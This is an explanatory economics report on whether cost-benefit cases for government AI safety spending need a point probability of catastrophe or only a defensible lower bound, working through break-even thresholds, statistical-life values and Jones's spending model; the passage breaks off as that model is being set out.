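# Whether economic cases for AI safety spending need a point probability or only a floor

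## The decision, the missing number and the terms

Governments usually use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Analysts put a money value on the harm the measure might prevent, multiply it by how much the measure lowers the chance of that harm, and compare the result with the cost. In the past few years, several economists have applied this method to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly to the risk that advanced AI leads to human extinction, either because someone uses it to make a weapon or because people lose control of it. They tend to conclude that governments should spend far more than they do now to reduce this risk. But the calculation depends on the probability of extinction, and there is no agreed figure for it.

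Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, says in an article the school published in January that "we don't quite know what the risk is" (Gilson, 2026). He adds that the risk is "there and not zero", that life is very valuable, and that this is enough to call for large-scale action.

The inference can be sound. People buy fire insurance without knowing the chance that their house will burn down, because they are confident it is high enough to justify the premium. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reason the same way about nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They write that their estimates need not be accurate, since "it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value".

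Unlike "some low value", "not zero" doesn't specify a number. A chance of one in a trillion is not zero, but no finance ministry would act on it. Jones goes on to give a figure ("even if the probability is 1%"). In the model behind his remarks, from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays at its baseline value. So the claim worth arguing about is that the risk is at least as high as some particular value, which depends on what the government is trying to decide.

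### Three decisions

The narrowest decision is whether one given programme is worth its cost. Suppose the US government could spend $100 billion on a package of AI safety measures (the sum Gans uses in *i think we will be ok* when he describes Jones's case). The package breaks even at some probability of catastrophe, and the government only needs to know whether the true probability is higher than that, not how much higher.

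Deciding how much to spend in total is harder. The first few billion go to the most promising work, and later billions presumably buy less. A government should keep spending until the next billion no longer pays for itself. That point depends on the probability, so a 5% risk supports a bigger budget than a 1% risk does. A government that knows only that the risk is at least 1% may be able to work out a minimum budget, but not the best one.

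Another decision is whether to develop the technology at all, or to delay it. A higher probability counts against going ahead, but going ahead also has large benefits, such as faster growth and perhaps longer lives. Someone who wants to go ahead has to show that the risk is low enough. Knowing that it is at least 1% doesn't help, because it could still be 60%.

Jones treats the last two separately. In a 2024 paper he asked what extinction risk would be acceptable in exchange for faster growth. In the 2025 paper he assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, make the same distinction and assume that nobody can halt AI development when they consider safety spending.

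In practice, the decision about safety spending may not be separable from the decision about AI development. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points out that most of the leading proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Research grants are mostly a matter of money. But a rule that makes companies pass lengthy tests before they release a model also delays the model's benefits, and an estimate of the rule's cost has to include that delay. The more a safety programme relies on slowing development, the more the decision to fund it becomes a decision about development.

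### The terms and the basic test

The *catastrophe probability* is the chance that AI causes a stated catastrophe over a stated period if the government does not spend the extra money under discussion. The catastrophe here is human extinction unless another is named. Shulman and Thornley use a wider definition, any event that kills at least 5 billion people. Jones applies his 1% benchmark to the next two decades in one passage and to the next decade or so in another, but 1% over ten years is roughly twice the annual risk of 1% over twenty.

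A *point probability* is a single figure for the probability of catastrophe, such as 5%, which is about what the median AI researcher gives in some surveys. A *floor* is a value one can defend as a lower bound on that probability, and a *ceiling* is a value one can defend as an upper bound. A floor is different from a cautious best guess. People whose best guesses are 1% and 10% can both accept a floor of 0.5%, which is a large part of its appeal.

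The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, gives an everyday example of a floor in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014). He imagines a property company that doesn't know what rent some flats will fetch. It does know that worse flats nearby rent for $900 a month and that it needs only $800 to make the investment worthwhile, so it goes ahead. Sunstein applies floors and ceilings to the benefits of a measure, while this report applies them to a probability. The reasoning carries over because the benefits are calculated partly from the probability.

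To value the loss, US agencies start from the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, not on the worth of any particular person. Suppose, as Sunstein does, that people will pay at most $90 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. A hundred thousand such people would together pay $9 million to eliminate a risk that would on average have killed one of them, so the VSL is $9 million. Economists estimate the VSL by asking people directly, or from what people pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The evidence is noisy (a car worker may have little idea how dangerous his factory is), but $10 million is now a common round figure in US practice.

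*Willingness to pay* is the most that a person or a society would give up to remove a stated risk, not a recommended budget. In Sunstein's example, it is $90 per person. Growiec and Prettner calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even if the probability is as low as estimated by Yann LeCun, one of the least worried AI experts. But that figure is for eliminating the risk entirely, which no available programme can do. A programme that removes a small part of the risk is worth correspondingly less.

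The *expected value* of an uncertain outcome is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities, so a 1% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10. *Discounting* means reducing the value of a future benefit by a fixed percentage, the discount rate, for each year of delay, because people prefer to have things sooner and because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere. The discount rate matters a good deal. Shulman and Thornley value one reduction in risk at $1.27 trillion if it came immediately, but at $646 billion if it came in ten years and the discount rate were 7%. At 3%, it would be about $945 billion.

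That leaves what the programme does. *Absolute risk reduction* is the fall in the catastrophe probability, in percentage points. *Relative risk reduction* is the share of the probability that the programme removes. If a programme takes a risk from 1% to 0.9%, the relative reduction is 10% and the absolute reduction is 0.1 percentage points. (People who say that a programme "cuts the risk by 1%" could mean either, and in this example the two readings differ by a factor of a hundred.)

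Write *p* for the catastrophe probability, *r* for the relative risk reduction, *V* for the value of the loss and *C* for the cost, with *V* and *C* both discounted to today. A programme passes the basic test if

*p* × *r* × *V* ≥ *C*

The product *p* × *r* is the absolute risk reduction, so the test compares the expected value of the harm averted with the cost of averting it. Setting the two equal gives two thresholds. The *break-even risk reduction*, *C* / *V*, is the absolute reduction at which benefits equal cost. The *break-even probability*, *C* / (*r* × *V*), is the probability of catastrophe at which they are equal for a programme with a known relative effect.

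Regulators already work this way when they can't put a figure on benefits. Sunstein supposes that a financial crisis would cost $1 trillion and that a rule to make one less likely costs $5 billion. The break-even risk reduction is then 0.5 percentage points, or 1 in 200. If the rule would stop a quarter of the crises that would otherwise occur, the break-even probability of a crisis is 2%. An official who is sure the probability is higher than that doesn't need to know exactly what it is.

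The *risk cutoff* for a decision to develop or delay a technology is the highest probability of catastrophe at which development is still worthwhile, given its benefits. It depends heavily on the *risk aversion coefficient*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At a coefficient of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before and total well-being has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth can compensate for only a limited risk of death.

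### A guard rail

An example without AI shows how much a floor on the probability can settle. A new county road runs along a steep drop, and the engineer can put up a guard rail for $200,000. She is confident that it would prevent 80% of deaths from cars going over the edge. For simplicity, this example assumes that during the rail's life there will be either one such crash, killing one person, or none, and it ignores discounting. The road has no crash history, so she doesn't know the chance of the crash.

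With a VSL of $10 million, the break-even probability is $200,000 divided by 80% of $10 million, or 2.5%. The engineer looks up older roads in the county, all with wider bends and gentler slopes, and finds that about one in ten had a fatal crash over a similar period. Her road is plainly more dangerous, so she can defend 10% as a floor. At 10%, the rail brings benefits of $800,000, four times its cost. She should build it whether the true figure is 15% or 50%, so further research into the accident rate would be a waste of her time.

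Now a supplier offers a heavier barrier, which costs $500,000 and would prevent 95% of the deaths. At the floor, its benefits are $950,000, so it also passes the basic test. The extra $300,000 buys another 15 percentage points of relative risk reduction, worth $1.5 million multiplied by the probability, so the barrier is better than the rail only if the probability is above 20%. She should buy the rail if the probability is 12% and the barrier if it is 40%, and both probabilities are consistent with a floor of 10%. Sunstein makes the same point when he writes that an agency with a floor may be well placed to say whether benefits justify costs and still find it very hard to say which option is best.

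Suppose neither rail nor barrier will hold in the soft ground, and the county has to decide whether to open the road at all. The road is worth $3 million to drivers, not counting the crash. Opening it makes sense only if the chance of the crash is below the risk cutoff of 30%. The 10% floor doesn't show whether it is. A ceiling of 25% would justify opening the road, while a floor could only justify keeping it closed, and only if the engineer could defend one above 30%.

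### What a floor argument assumes

An argument from a floor to a decision to spend rests on two premises. One is that the floor is defensible. The engineer could look at older roads, but there are no past cases of advanced AI to look at. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, grants that saying a risk is at least 10% is less demanding than saying it is 15%. But he thinks a reliable bound "may be too much to expect" from officials who turned to bounds precisely because they could not produce a reliable estimate. Many of the biases he lists, such as optimism and treating small risks as no risk, would lead officials to set the floor too low, which would make some good programmes fail the test but would not let bad ones pass. Confirmation bias is more worrying, because people who already favour a programme can convince themselves of a floor above the break-even point, and outsiders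 will have trouble detecting the error. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but asks how the public could judge whether policymakers are spending enough when the probability is "subjective and uncertain".

The other premise is that the case for spending grows stronger as the probability rises. If it does, a programme that passes at the floor also passes at every higher probability, which is the only reason one can stop at the floor. In the basic test this holds as long as the relative risk reduction, *r*, stays constant, since doubling *p* then doubles the benefits. But *r* may fall as *p* rises. Someone may think catastrophe very likely because she thinks the technical problem of controlling advanced AI is close to hopeless, and in that case she should also expect little from money spent on it. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the risk if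 the probability is 1%, but only a thousandth if it is 50%. The absolute risk reduction is 0.1 percentage points in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so a programme that needs 0.07 to break even passes at the floor and fails at the higher probability. The test therefore has to use the lowest absolute risk reduction anywhere in the plausible range, which may not occur at the lowest probability.

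## Valuing the loss and finding the break-even risk reduction

### From a pay premium to everyone's death

US agencies get their VSL mainly from wage data. Economists compare workers who are alike in skill, age and region but face different risks of dying on the job, and estimate how much of the difference in pay is compensation for the danger. If roofers face an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and earn $1,000 more for it, the VSL is $10 million. European agencies rely more on surveys, as Shulman and Thornley note. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body that writes the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis, prefers evidence from actual choices. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) tells analysts who use a survey to check that people offer more money for more of the good. If someone would pay $50 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk and also $50 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk,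 their answers don't show how much they value reducing risk.

The estimates vary fairly widely. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

To value a catastrophe, economists multiply the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the number of people who would die. For the United States, with 340 million people and a VSL of $10 million, the result is $3.4 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year. This figure is shorthand for what people would pay to avoid small risks, and it doesn't assume that anyone could or would pay the full amount. If each of 340 million people would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, then together they would pay $3.4 billion to avoid a one-in-a-million chance that they all die.

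This assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk removed, which is reasonable for small risks but fails for large ones because people run out of money. A roofer who wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk could not pay $5 million to escape a 50% risk. OMB warns against borrowing a value from a study of "small, marginal changes" when the policy involves much larger ones, and its 2003 guidance gave a similar warning. Multiplying $3.4 quadrillion by 20% to find what Americans would pay to escape a 20% chance of extinction would ignore that warning.

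The warning applies less to a $100 billion programme, because the relevant quantity is the change in each person's risk, which is likely to be small even if the probability of catastrophe is large. The programme can break even with a smaller change in risk than those in the wage studies.

The multiplication also treats a death in an extinction as worth the same as any other death. Chevalier notes this assumption in Jones's work and says that it has precedents but may not match what societies are willing to pay. There are reasons to adjust in both directions. Shulman and Thornley note that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the UK Treasury have each recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths in accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die, and they think the same is true of nuclear winter or an engineered plague. Extinction would also destroy things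 that a roofer doesn't consider when he negotiates his pay, such as the future of his country. On the other hand, a mother who buys a safer car is paying partly so that her children won't have to live without her, and that reason doesn't apply if they would die too. The net effect of these adjustments is hard to estimate, so most authors make none.

### Posner, Matheny, and Shulman and Thornley

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to the end of the world in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He looked at asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. According to Parson (2007), in a review of the book titled *The Big One*, Posner set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they were decades of scientific progress away. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. That is low by the standards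 of later work, though Mises Daily, the online magazine of a libertarian institute, treated the number as a reductio ad absurdum of the approach. It comes to less than $100,000 for each person alive in 2004, while Posner himself used $7 million per life when he valued a bioterrorist attack on the United States. Even at $600 trillion, a $100 billion programme would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.017 percentage points, or 1 in 6,000.

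Posner believed that the method was useful even when the probabilities were "only wide bounds or slightly informed speculation", in Parson's summary. Parson agreed that all four risks deserved more attention, but he thought that Posner had reached this conclusion through separate arguments about each risk and that the general method contributed little. The accelerator case shows why he might be right, since wide bounds are good enough only when both fall on the same side of the break-even point. Some physicists had raised the possibility that a new collider at Brookhaven would produce a particle that converts all the matter it touches. Parson reports that the laboratory's risk assessors put an upper limit of 1 in 500,000 a year on this, with alternative limits of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500 billion under different assumptions. With a loss of $600 trillion, the alternative limits imply an expected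 loss of at most $12 billion a year or at most $1,200 a year. The first figure could be a reason to close the laboratory, but the second is too small to matter.

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny counted future people as well. In his main example, a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids halves the risk of an extinction-level impact over a century, from about 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion. The system then saves an expected 8 billion years of life at $2.50 each, far less than the tens of thousands of dollars that health systems will pay for a year of life.

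The cost per year of life is this low almost entirely because the estimate counts people who don't exist yet. If one counts only the 6.6 billion people who were alive in 2007 and gives each of them another 40 years, the same system saves around 130,000 years of life in expectation, at about $150,000 per year, which is expensive but not absurd. Counting future generations therefore lowers the cost of a year of life by a factor of about 60,000, far more than any dispute about the VSL could change it.

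Counting future generations can justify spending more than the world produces, even on a small risk. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) describes a calculation by the journalist Bryan Walsh, who starts from an estimate that 3 quadrillion people could be born over the next 50 million years. He values each life at only $50,000, which puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion. On these numbers, spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence would make sense, which is over nine times the output of the world economy. The implied risk is about 1 in 200,000 a year.

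Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out for this reason. They argue that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, so a government can't assume it on their behalf. They add that anyone who does accept the premise must also accept extreme sacrifices by people alive today in return for minute reductions in risk, which voters would not tolerate. They note that Posner had seen something like this second problem. They also object to a shortcut that they find in Matheny's paper, which calculates the cost per life using future people and then compares it with a threshold that governments use for present people. If governments funded everything that passed this test, most citizens would find the total cost unacceptable.

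Their own calculation therefore covers only Americans. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together, these risks come to about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly over the century. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least 5 billion people out of at most 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

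They then cost a package of measures against all three risks at under $400 billion for the decade and suppose that it would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 330 million, that would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They use the lowest VSL in the Department of Transportation's range and assume the government pays everything at the start, while the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounted at 7%, the benefit is the $646 billion mentioned earlier, well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. That share is worth $517 billion, so the benefit still exceeds the cost if the government ignores children born during the decade. With more typical inputs (a VSL of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

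If cutting risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $400 billion breaks even with a cut of about 0.06 points. Most of that $400 billion is for pandemic preparedness, including about $120 billion for a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. At most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On the paper's assumptions, that part would break even if it cut risk by about 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000. The paper therefore offers much more support for a $10 billion AI programme than for a $100 billion one.

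### A $100 billion programme

The break-even risk reduction for the $100 billion programme is the cost divided by the value of the loss:

$100 billion / $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 0.003 percentage points

That is about 1 in 34,000. The programme costs each American $294. At a VSL of $10 million, a typical American would pay that much to reduce her risk of death by 1 in 34,000. So the programme breaks even if it reduces everyone's risk by that amount, which would save 10,000 lives in expectation.

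The figure changes with the assumptions, but not by as much as one might fear:

| Version | Value of the loss | Break-even risk reduction | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million Americans at $10 million each | $3.4 quadrillion | 0.0029 points | 1 in 34,000 |
| Half the VSL | $1.7 quadrillion | 0.0059 points | 1 in 17,000 |
| Benefit arrives in ten years, discounted at 7% | $1.7 quadrillion | 0.0058 points | 1 in 17,000 |
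| Rest of the world added at $1 million each | $11.3 quadrillion | 0.0009 points | 1 in 113,000 |
| Next 30 years of US births added at half weight | $3.9 quadrillion | 0.0025 points | 1 in 39,000 |

Halving the VSL doubles the break-even risk reduction, and a ten-year delay at a 7% discount rate nearly doubles it. With both changes, the programme has to cut the risk by 0.012 percentage points, or about 1 in 8,600, to break even.

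The fourth row uses an assumed average VSL of $1 million for the 7.9 billion people outside the United States. This is lower than the American figure because people in poorer countries have less to spend on safety, so studies there find lower VSLs (Chevalier puts the European figure at about half the American one). Even so, their lives add more than twice as much to the total as American lives do, because there are so many of them. If the United States valued every life at $10 million, the break-even risk reduction would fall to about 1 in 820,000. Shulman and Thornley also suggest that a programme too expensive for one country may be worthwhile for several countries that split the cost, and give the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 points.

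The last row gives a modest weight to future people. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, so about 108 million will be born over 30 years. People who don't exist can't pay for their own safety, so the half weight stands for what present Americans might be willing to pay on behalf of their children and grandchildren. Including these future people hardly changes the result because their number is limited. Walsh's 3 quadrillion future people, even at $50,000 each, would lower the break-even risk reduction to 1 in 1.5 billion, and the government would then have to fund almost any proposal that came with some account of how it might help.

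The break-even probability is the break-even risk reduction divided by the relative risk reduction, *r*. If the programme removes 10% of the risk, the probability of catastrophe must be at least 0.03% for the programme to break even. The minimum rises to 0.3% if the programme removes 1% of the risk, and to 3% if it removes 0.1%. A floor of 1% is enough in the first two cases but not in the third.

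### Working backwards from the money

The same equation can be solved for the probability, a method Posner called inverse cost-benefit analysis. Dividing what a government already spends on a risk by the size of the loss gives the probability at which that spending would make sense. In a talk reported by Reason, a libertarian magazine, Posner imagined terrorists releasing a plague that kills 100 million Americans. He valued the deaths at $7 million each, or $700 trillion, and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, so it was behaving as if the annual probability were 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the real probability was much higher.

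He didn't need to say how much higher, so his argument is an early case of reasoning from a floor. But the figure of 1 in 500,000 depends on an unstated assumption that $2 billion a year removes the risk entirely. If the research prevents only one attack in ten, spending $2 billion makes sense only when the annual probability is at least 1 in 50,000. The calculation also doesn't show whether another billion dollars would be worth spending. A government that believed the risk was 1 in 1,000 might still stop at $2 billion if it had run out of useful experiments to fund.

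The test that Sunstein applied to financial regulation is official practice in the United States, where it is known as break-even or threshold analysis. In the 2003 text of Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing major regulations, OMB tells agencies to use the test when they can't put a value on an important benefit. The 2023 revision kept the method but changed some of the inputs. Under the 2003 text, analysts focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report foreign effects separately. The draft revision, as Hay and Xie (2023) summarise it, extended the analysis to noncitizens living abroad. OMB also replaced the 3% and 7% discount rates with a main rate of 2%. Both changes raised the estimated value of reducing catastrophic risk, because more lives counted and future benefits were discounted less.

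The 2023 text was in force for little more than a year. According to *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025), the new Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025, and OMB followed with a memo on the rescission and reinstatement dated 12 February. OMB's list of memoranda runs to late June 2026 and includes nothing further on Circular A-4, so the 2003 text is almost certainly still in force in October 2026. A large spending programme would in any case come under Circular A-94, which covers federal programmes and not regulations. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) withdrew the 2023 version and brought back the 1992 one, which has a standard discount rate of 7%. An official justifying the $100 billion programme today would therefore count American lives, mention the others separately and discount at 7%. If the benefit came after ten years,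 she would need a risk reduction of about 0.006 points.

It is less clear whether anyone in government would ask her for the calculation. Robinson, who has worked on such analyses for four decades, says that agencies often ignore the guidance and that the analyses of some major rules contain no quantified benefits. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of controlling air pollution while it looked for alternatives, saying that its figures had conveyed more certainty than was justified. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) describes the angry response. There are decades of data on deaths from air pollution, so an agency that finds those estimates too uncertain to monetise is unlikely to be comfortable with estimates of human extinction.

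Break-even analysis especially suits homeland security, because agencies can estimate the cost of a security measure but seldom know how many attacks it will prevent. In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security proposed national standards for driving licences under the REAL ID Act, at a cost of about $23 billion over ten years. It valued the loss from another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 at about $64 billion counting only the immediate losses, and at about $375 billion including longer-run economic damage. The standards would break even if they cut the annual probability of such an attack by 3.6 percentage points using the lower valuation, or by 0.61 points using the higher one.

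Those reductions are small but demanding, because a measure can't cut an annual probability by 3.6 percentage points unless that probability is at least 3.6%. On the lower valuation, better driving licences that prevented every attack like September 11th would break even only if such attacks would otherwise happen at least every 28 years or so. If the licences prevented one attack in ten, the annual probability would have to be 36% on the lower valuation and about 6% on the higher. The department could offer reasons to think that secure licences would make terrorists' lives harder, but it had no estimate of how much harder, so readers had to judge for themselves whether the licences would reduce the risk enough.

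John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer who specialises in risk, used the method to argue for less spending. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they put the increase in US domestic security spending since 2001 at more than $75 billion a year. They assumed that the extra measures had removed 45% of the risk, which they considered generous. If each attack did $100 million of damage, about what they expected from a successful version of the failed 2010 Times Square car bomb, there would have to be 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, to justify the money.

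Nobody thinks that the United States would suffer four such attacks a day without the extra spending. Mueller and Stewart didn't need to know the true number, because any defensible ceiling on it was far below the break-even point. Their result depends on the kind of attack. If the main worry is a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, with losses in the trillions, far fewer attacks would justify the same budget, and the argument would have to be about probabilities as low as a few per cent a year. With AI the possible loss is extremely large, so the break-even point is very low, and a sceptic would need an extraordinarily low ceiling on the risk to reject a programme as Mueller and Stewart did. A sceptic could more easily argue that the programme wouldn't work.

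### What people pay to avoid extinction

VSLs are estimated from decisions about everyday risks, such as those from ladders and cars. Chevalier thinks a risk more like extinction is worth considering, and she chooses asteroids. A large asteroid could kill everyone, a smaller one could destroy a city, and a country that pays to deflect one protects other countries too.

The US Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of nearby objects more than 140 metres across, but at first gave it little money to do so. Serious work on deflection began around 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately hit a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier estimates that, without any defence, the annual risk of an asteroid destroying all or a substantial part of the United States is 2.4 in a million. She guesses that the American programme has halved this. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 12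 in a million, at a cost she rounds up to $3 billion. This saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, so the government paid about $0.75 million per life. Jones's benchmark for the same exercise is $7.5 million, ten times as much. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

If an American life is worth $0.75 million when everyone dies together, the loss in the running example shrinks to $255 trillion, and the $100 billion programme has to cut the risk by 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,550. With a ten-year delay discounted at 7%, it has to cut the risk by nearly 0.08 points. That is much more than 0.003 points, but still less than the 0.1 points that Shulman and Thornley attribute to their whole package.

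But $0.75 million probably doesn't measure what Americans are willing to pay. Buyers usually value a thing at more than its price. A family that buys one smoke alarm for $20 may have been willing to pay $200 for it. The asteroid figure shows a low value of life only if NASA could have bought more safety at the same price and the government refused. Chevalier assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that each extra dollar buys as much safety as the one before. She accepts that the implied value would be higher if that were false or if the mission had gone better than planners expected. She also suggests that the risk has been halved permanently, but counts only ten years of benefits. Counting a longer period would instead lower the implied value.

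She also offers two explanations for the low spending. Perhaps people mind extinction less than the sum of the individual deaths. (She cites the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who has questioned whether extinction would be bad at all.) If so, an analyst should use the lower value, because the whole justification for VSL is that it reflects what people want. Or perhaps people care a great deal but can't make sense of very small probabilities, and so never press politicians to act. The low spending is then a mistake, and copying it into the analysis would repeat it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that she cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA should not work on it. This fits the second explanation better, but it isn't strong evidence, since the respondents weren't asked to pay anything.

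Another explanation, which involves no confusion, is that each government may hope another will pay. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI than for asteroids, because countries can profit from a technology while others bear the cost of making it safe. A break-even analysis that counts only American lives still holds, since the programme pays for itself even if no other country contributes. But the analysis can't explain why a government would act on it instead of waiting.

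Even if people would pay the full VSL to avert any one catastrophe, they may not pay that much for each of several. A research summary by the American Economic Association gives the example of a society that deals with climate change and then considers asteroid defence. The asteroid risk is the same as before, but the defence is worth somewhat less because the society faces less risk overall. According to the research it describes, governments need to choose among whole sets of projects rather than approve them one by one. For a programme that costs $294 per person, the correction is probably small, since paying for it leaves people about as rich as they were. It would matter a lot for a plan to prevent a dozen catastrophes at a cost of several per cent of national income each.

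### Cheaper ways to save lives

At the break-even point, the $100 billion programme saves an expected 10,000 American lives at $10 million each. A health official could fairly object that she can save lives for less. Under the standard cost-benefit rule, a government should fund everything whose benefits exceed its costs, so both programmes should go ahead. But budgets are limited, and the two may compete. If the government has unfunded measures that would save American lives at $1 million each, the AI programme has to save at least 100,000 to be the better use of the money. That requires a risk reduction of 0.03 percentage points, ten times the original figure.

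Shulman and Thornley respond to this argument on its own terms. Analysts of medical treatments often use a threshold of $50,000 for each additional year of life in good health. Shulman and Thornley think that this threshold has no particular justification and that adjusting it only for inflation and growth since the mid-1990s would raise it above $100,000. At $100,000 a year, a 0.1-point cut in risk ten years from now is worth about $412 billion, slightly more than the $400 billion cost of their package. At $50,000, the benefit would be about $206 billion and the package as a whole would fail, although they believe that many of the individual measures would still pass. The whole package would also pass at $50,000 if it cut the risk by 0.5 points, which is their best estimate.

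The comparison is less favourable to the AI programme if foreign lives count equally. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for about $5,000. At that price $100 billion would save 20 million people, and an AI programme would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.24 points to save as many of the world's 8.2 billion people in expectation. This overstates what the government would be giving up, because there aren't enough good malaria programmes to absorb $100 billion at $5,000 a life. Even so, a programme that clears the 0.003-point bar is better than nothing but may not be the best use of the money.

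Cost-effectiveness can vary widely even among measures with the same purpose. In a 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved and armed marshals on flights about $180 million. An official with a convincing break-even analysis for aviation security as a whole could have spent most of the money on marshals. The same could happen with a $100 billion AI safety package, so it makes sense to run the break-even test on each large component separately.

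### When the bar is too low to be informative

Because the loss is so large, almost any programme needs only a tiny reduction in risk to break even. A $1 million research grant breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 3.4 billion. Nobody can tell by thinking about it whether a grant has that effect or none. For effects this small, judging whether a programme reaches the break-even point is no easier than estimating the probability of catastrophe, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

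The break-even figure also doesn't help choose between opposing proposals. One group might ask for $100 billion to slow down AI development, and another might ask for the same amount to speed it up so that a responsible country gets there first. Each can point out that its plan needs to cut the risk by only 1 in 34,000 to break even. They can't both be right, and the figure doesn't show which is wrong. It also leaves out the chance of doing harm. If a programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it, its expected benefit is zero, even though the first number is well above the break-even figure.

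Someone therefore has to argue that the effect is real, and the available arguments are better for some risks than for others. For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley can use history. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, which suggests an annual risk of about 1%, and one estimate puts COVID-19's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. On those figures, cutting the annual risk by 0.2 percentage points, a fifth of the total, is worth up to $32 billion a year. They think their pandemic measures would reduce the risk by more than that for less money, and their argument doesn't depend on extinction. For the package as a whole, including AI, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that match the available evidence about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar" and find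 it plausible that the package clears it. They may be right, but a reader who disagrees can't check the claim against past AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any.

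## How much to spend: Jones's model and its sensitivity to the probability

A programme can pass the break-even test and still be the wrong size. Jones built a model to find the best total budget, although he writes that he first found the question "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics".

Covid-19 changed Jones's mind. It killed 1.3 million people in the United States, a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and the country lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people stayed at home to avoid the disease. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice might make sense. He had also worked on an earlier paper about the pandemic, which assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and found that society would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid those deaths.

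Jones gives the comparison limited weight. He notes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The 1.3 million deaths also occurred despite the lost output, so the figures don't show how many deaths the 4% prevented. And a single loss of 4% of GDP is equivalent to only 0.4% a year for a decade, the period he considers for AI. Lashkari adds that Covid caused identifiable deaths and that the costs of avoiding it were well defined, while the risk from AI is more speculative and what the money would buy is less clear. He suggests climate change as another comparison, since its trends are easier to predict and the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on preventing it.

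Jones estimates the scale more directly from the value of a statistical life (VSL). At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than GDP per person of about $85,000. If the risk arrives within two decades, he says, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, "depending on the effectiveness of such investment". He uses the model to account for that effectiveness.

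### Consumption against survival

One decision-maker stands in for the whole population and divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a first period, which normally lasts ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. If people survive, they face no further risk from AI and consume all their income from then on. The decision-maker maximises

*u*(*c*) + [1 − *δ*(*x*)] × *β* × *L*

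Here *u*(*c*) is the utility of consumption in the first period, *x* is spending on safety, and *δ*(*x*) is the risk of extinction that remains after that spending. *L* is the utility of the rest of people's lives, and *β* discounts it because it comes later. Any money spent on *x* comes out of *c*.

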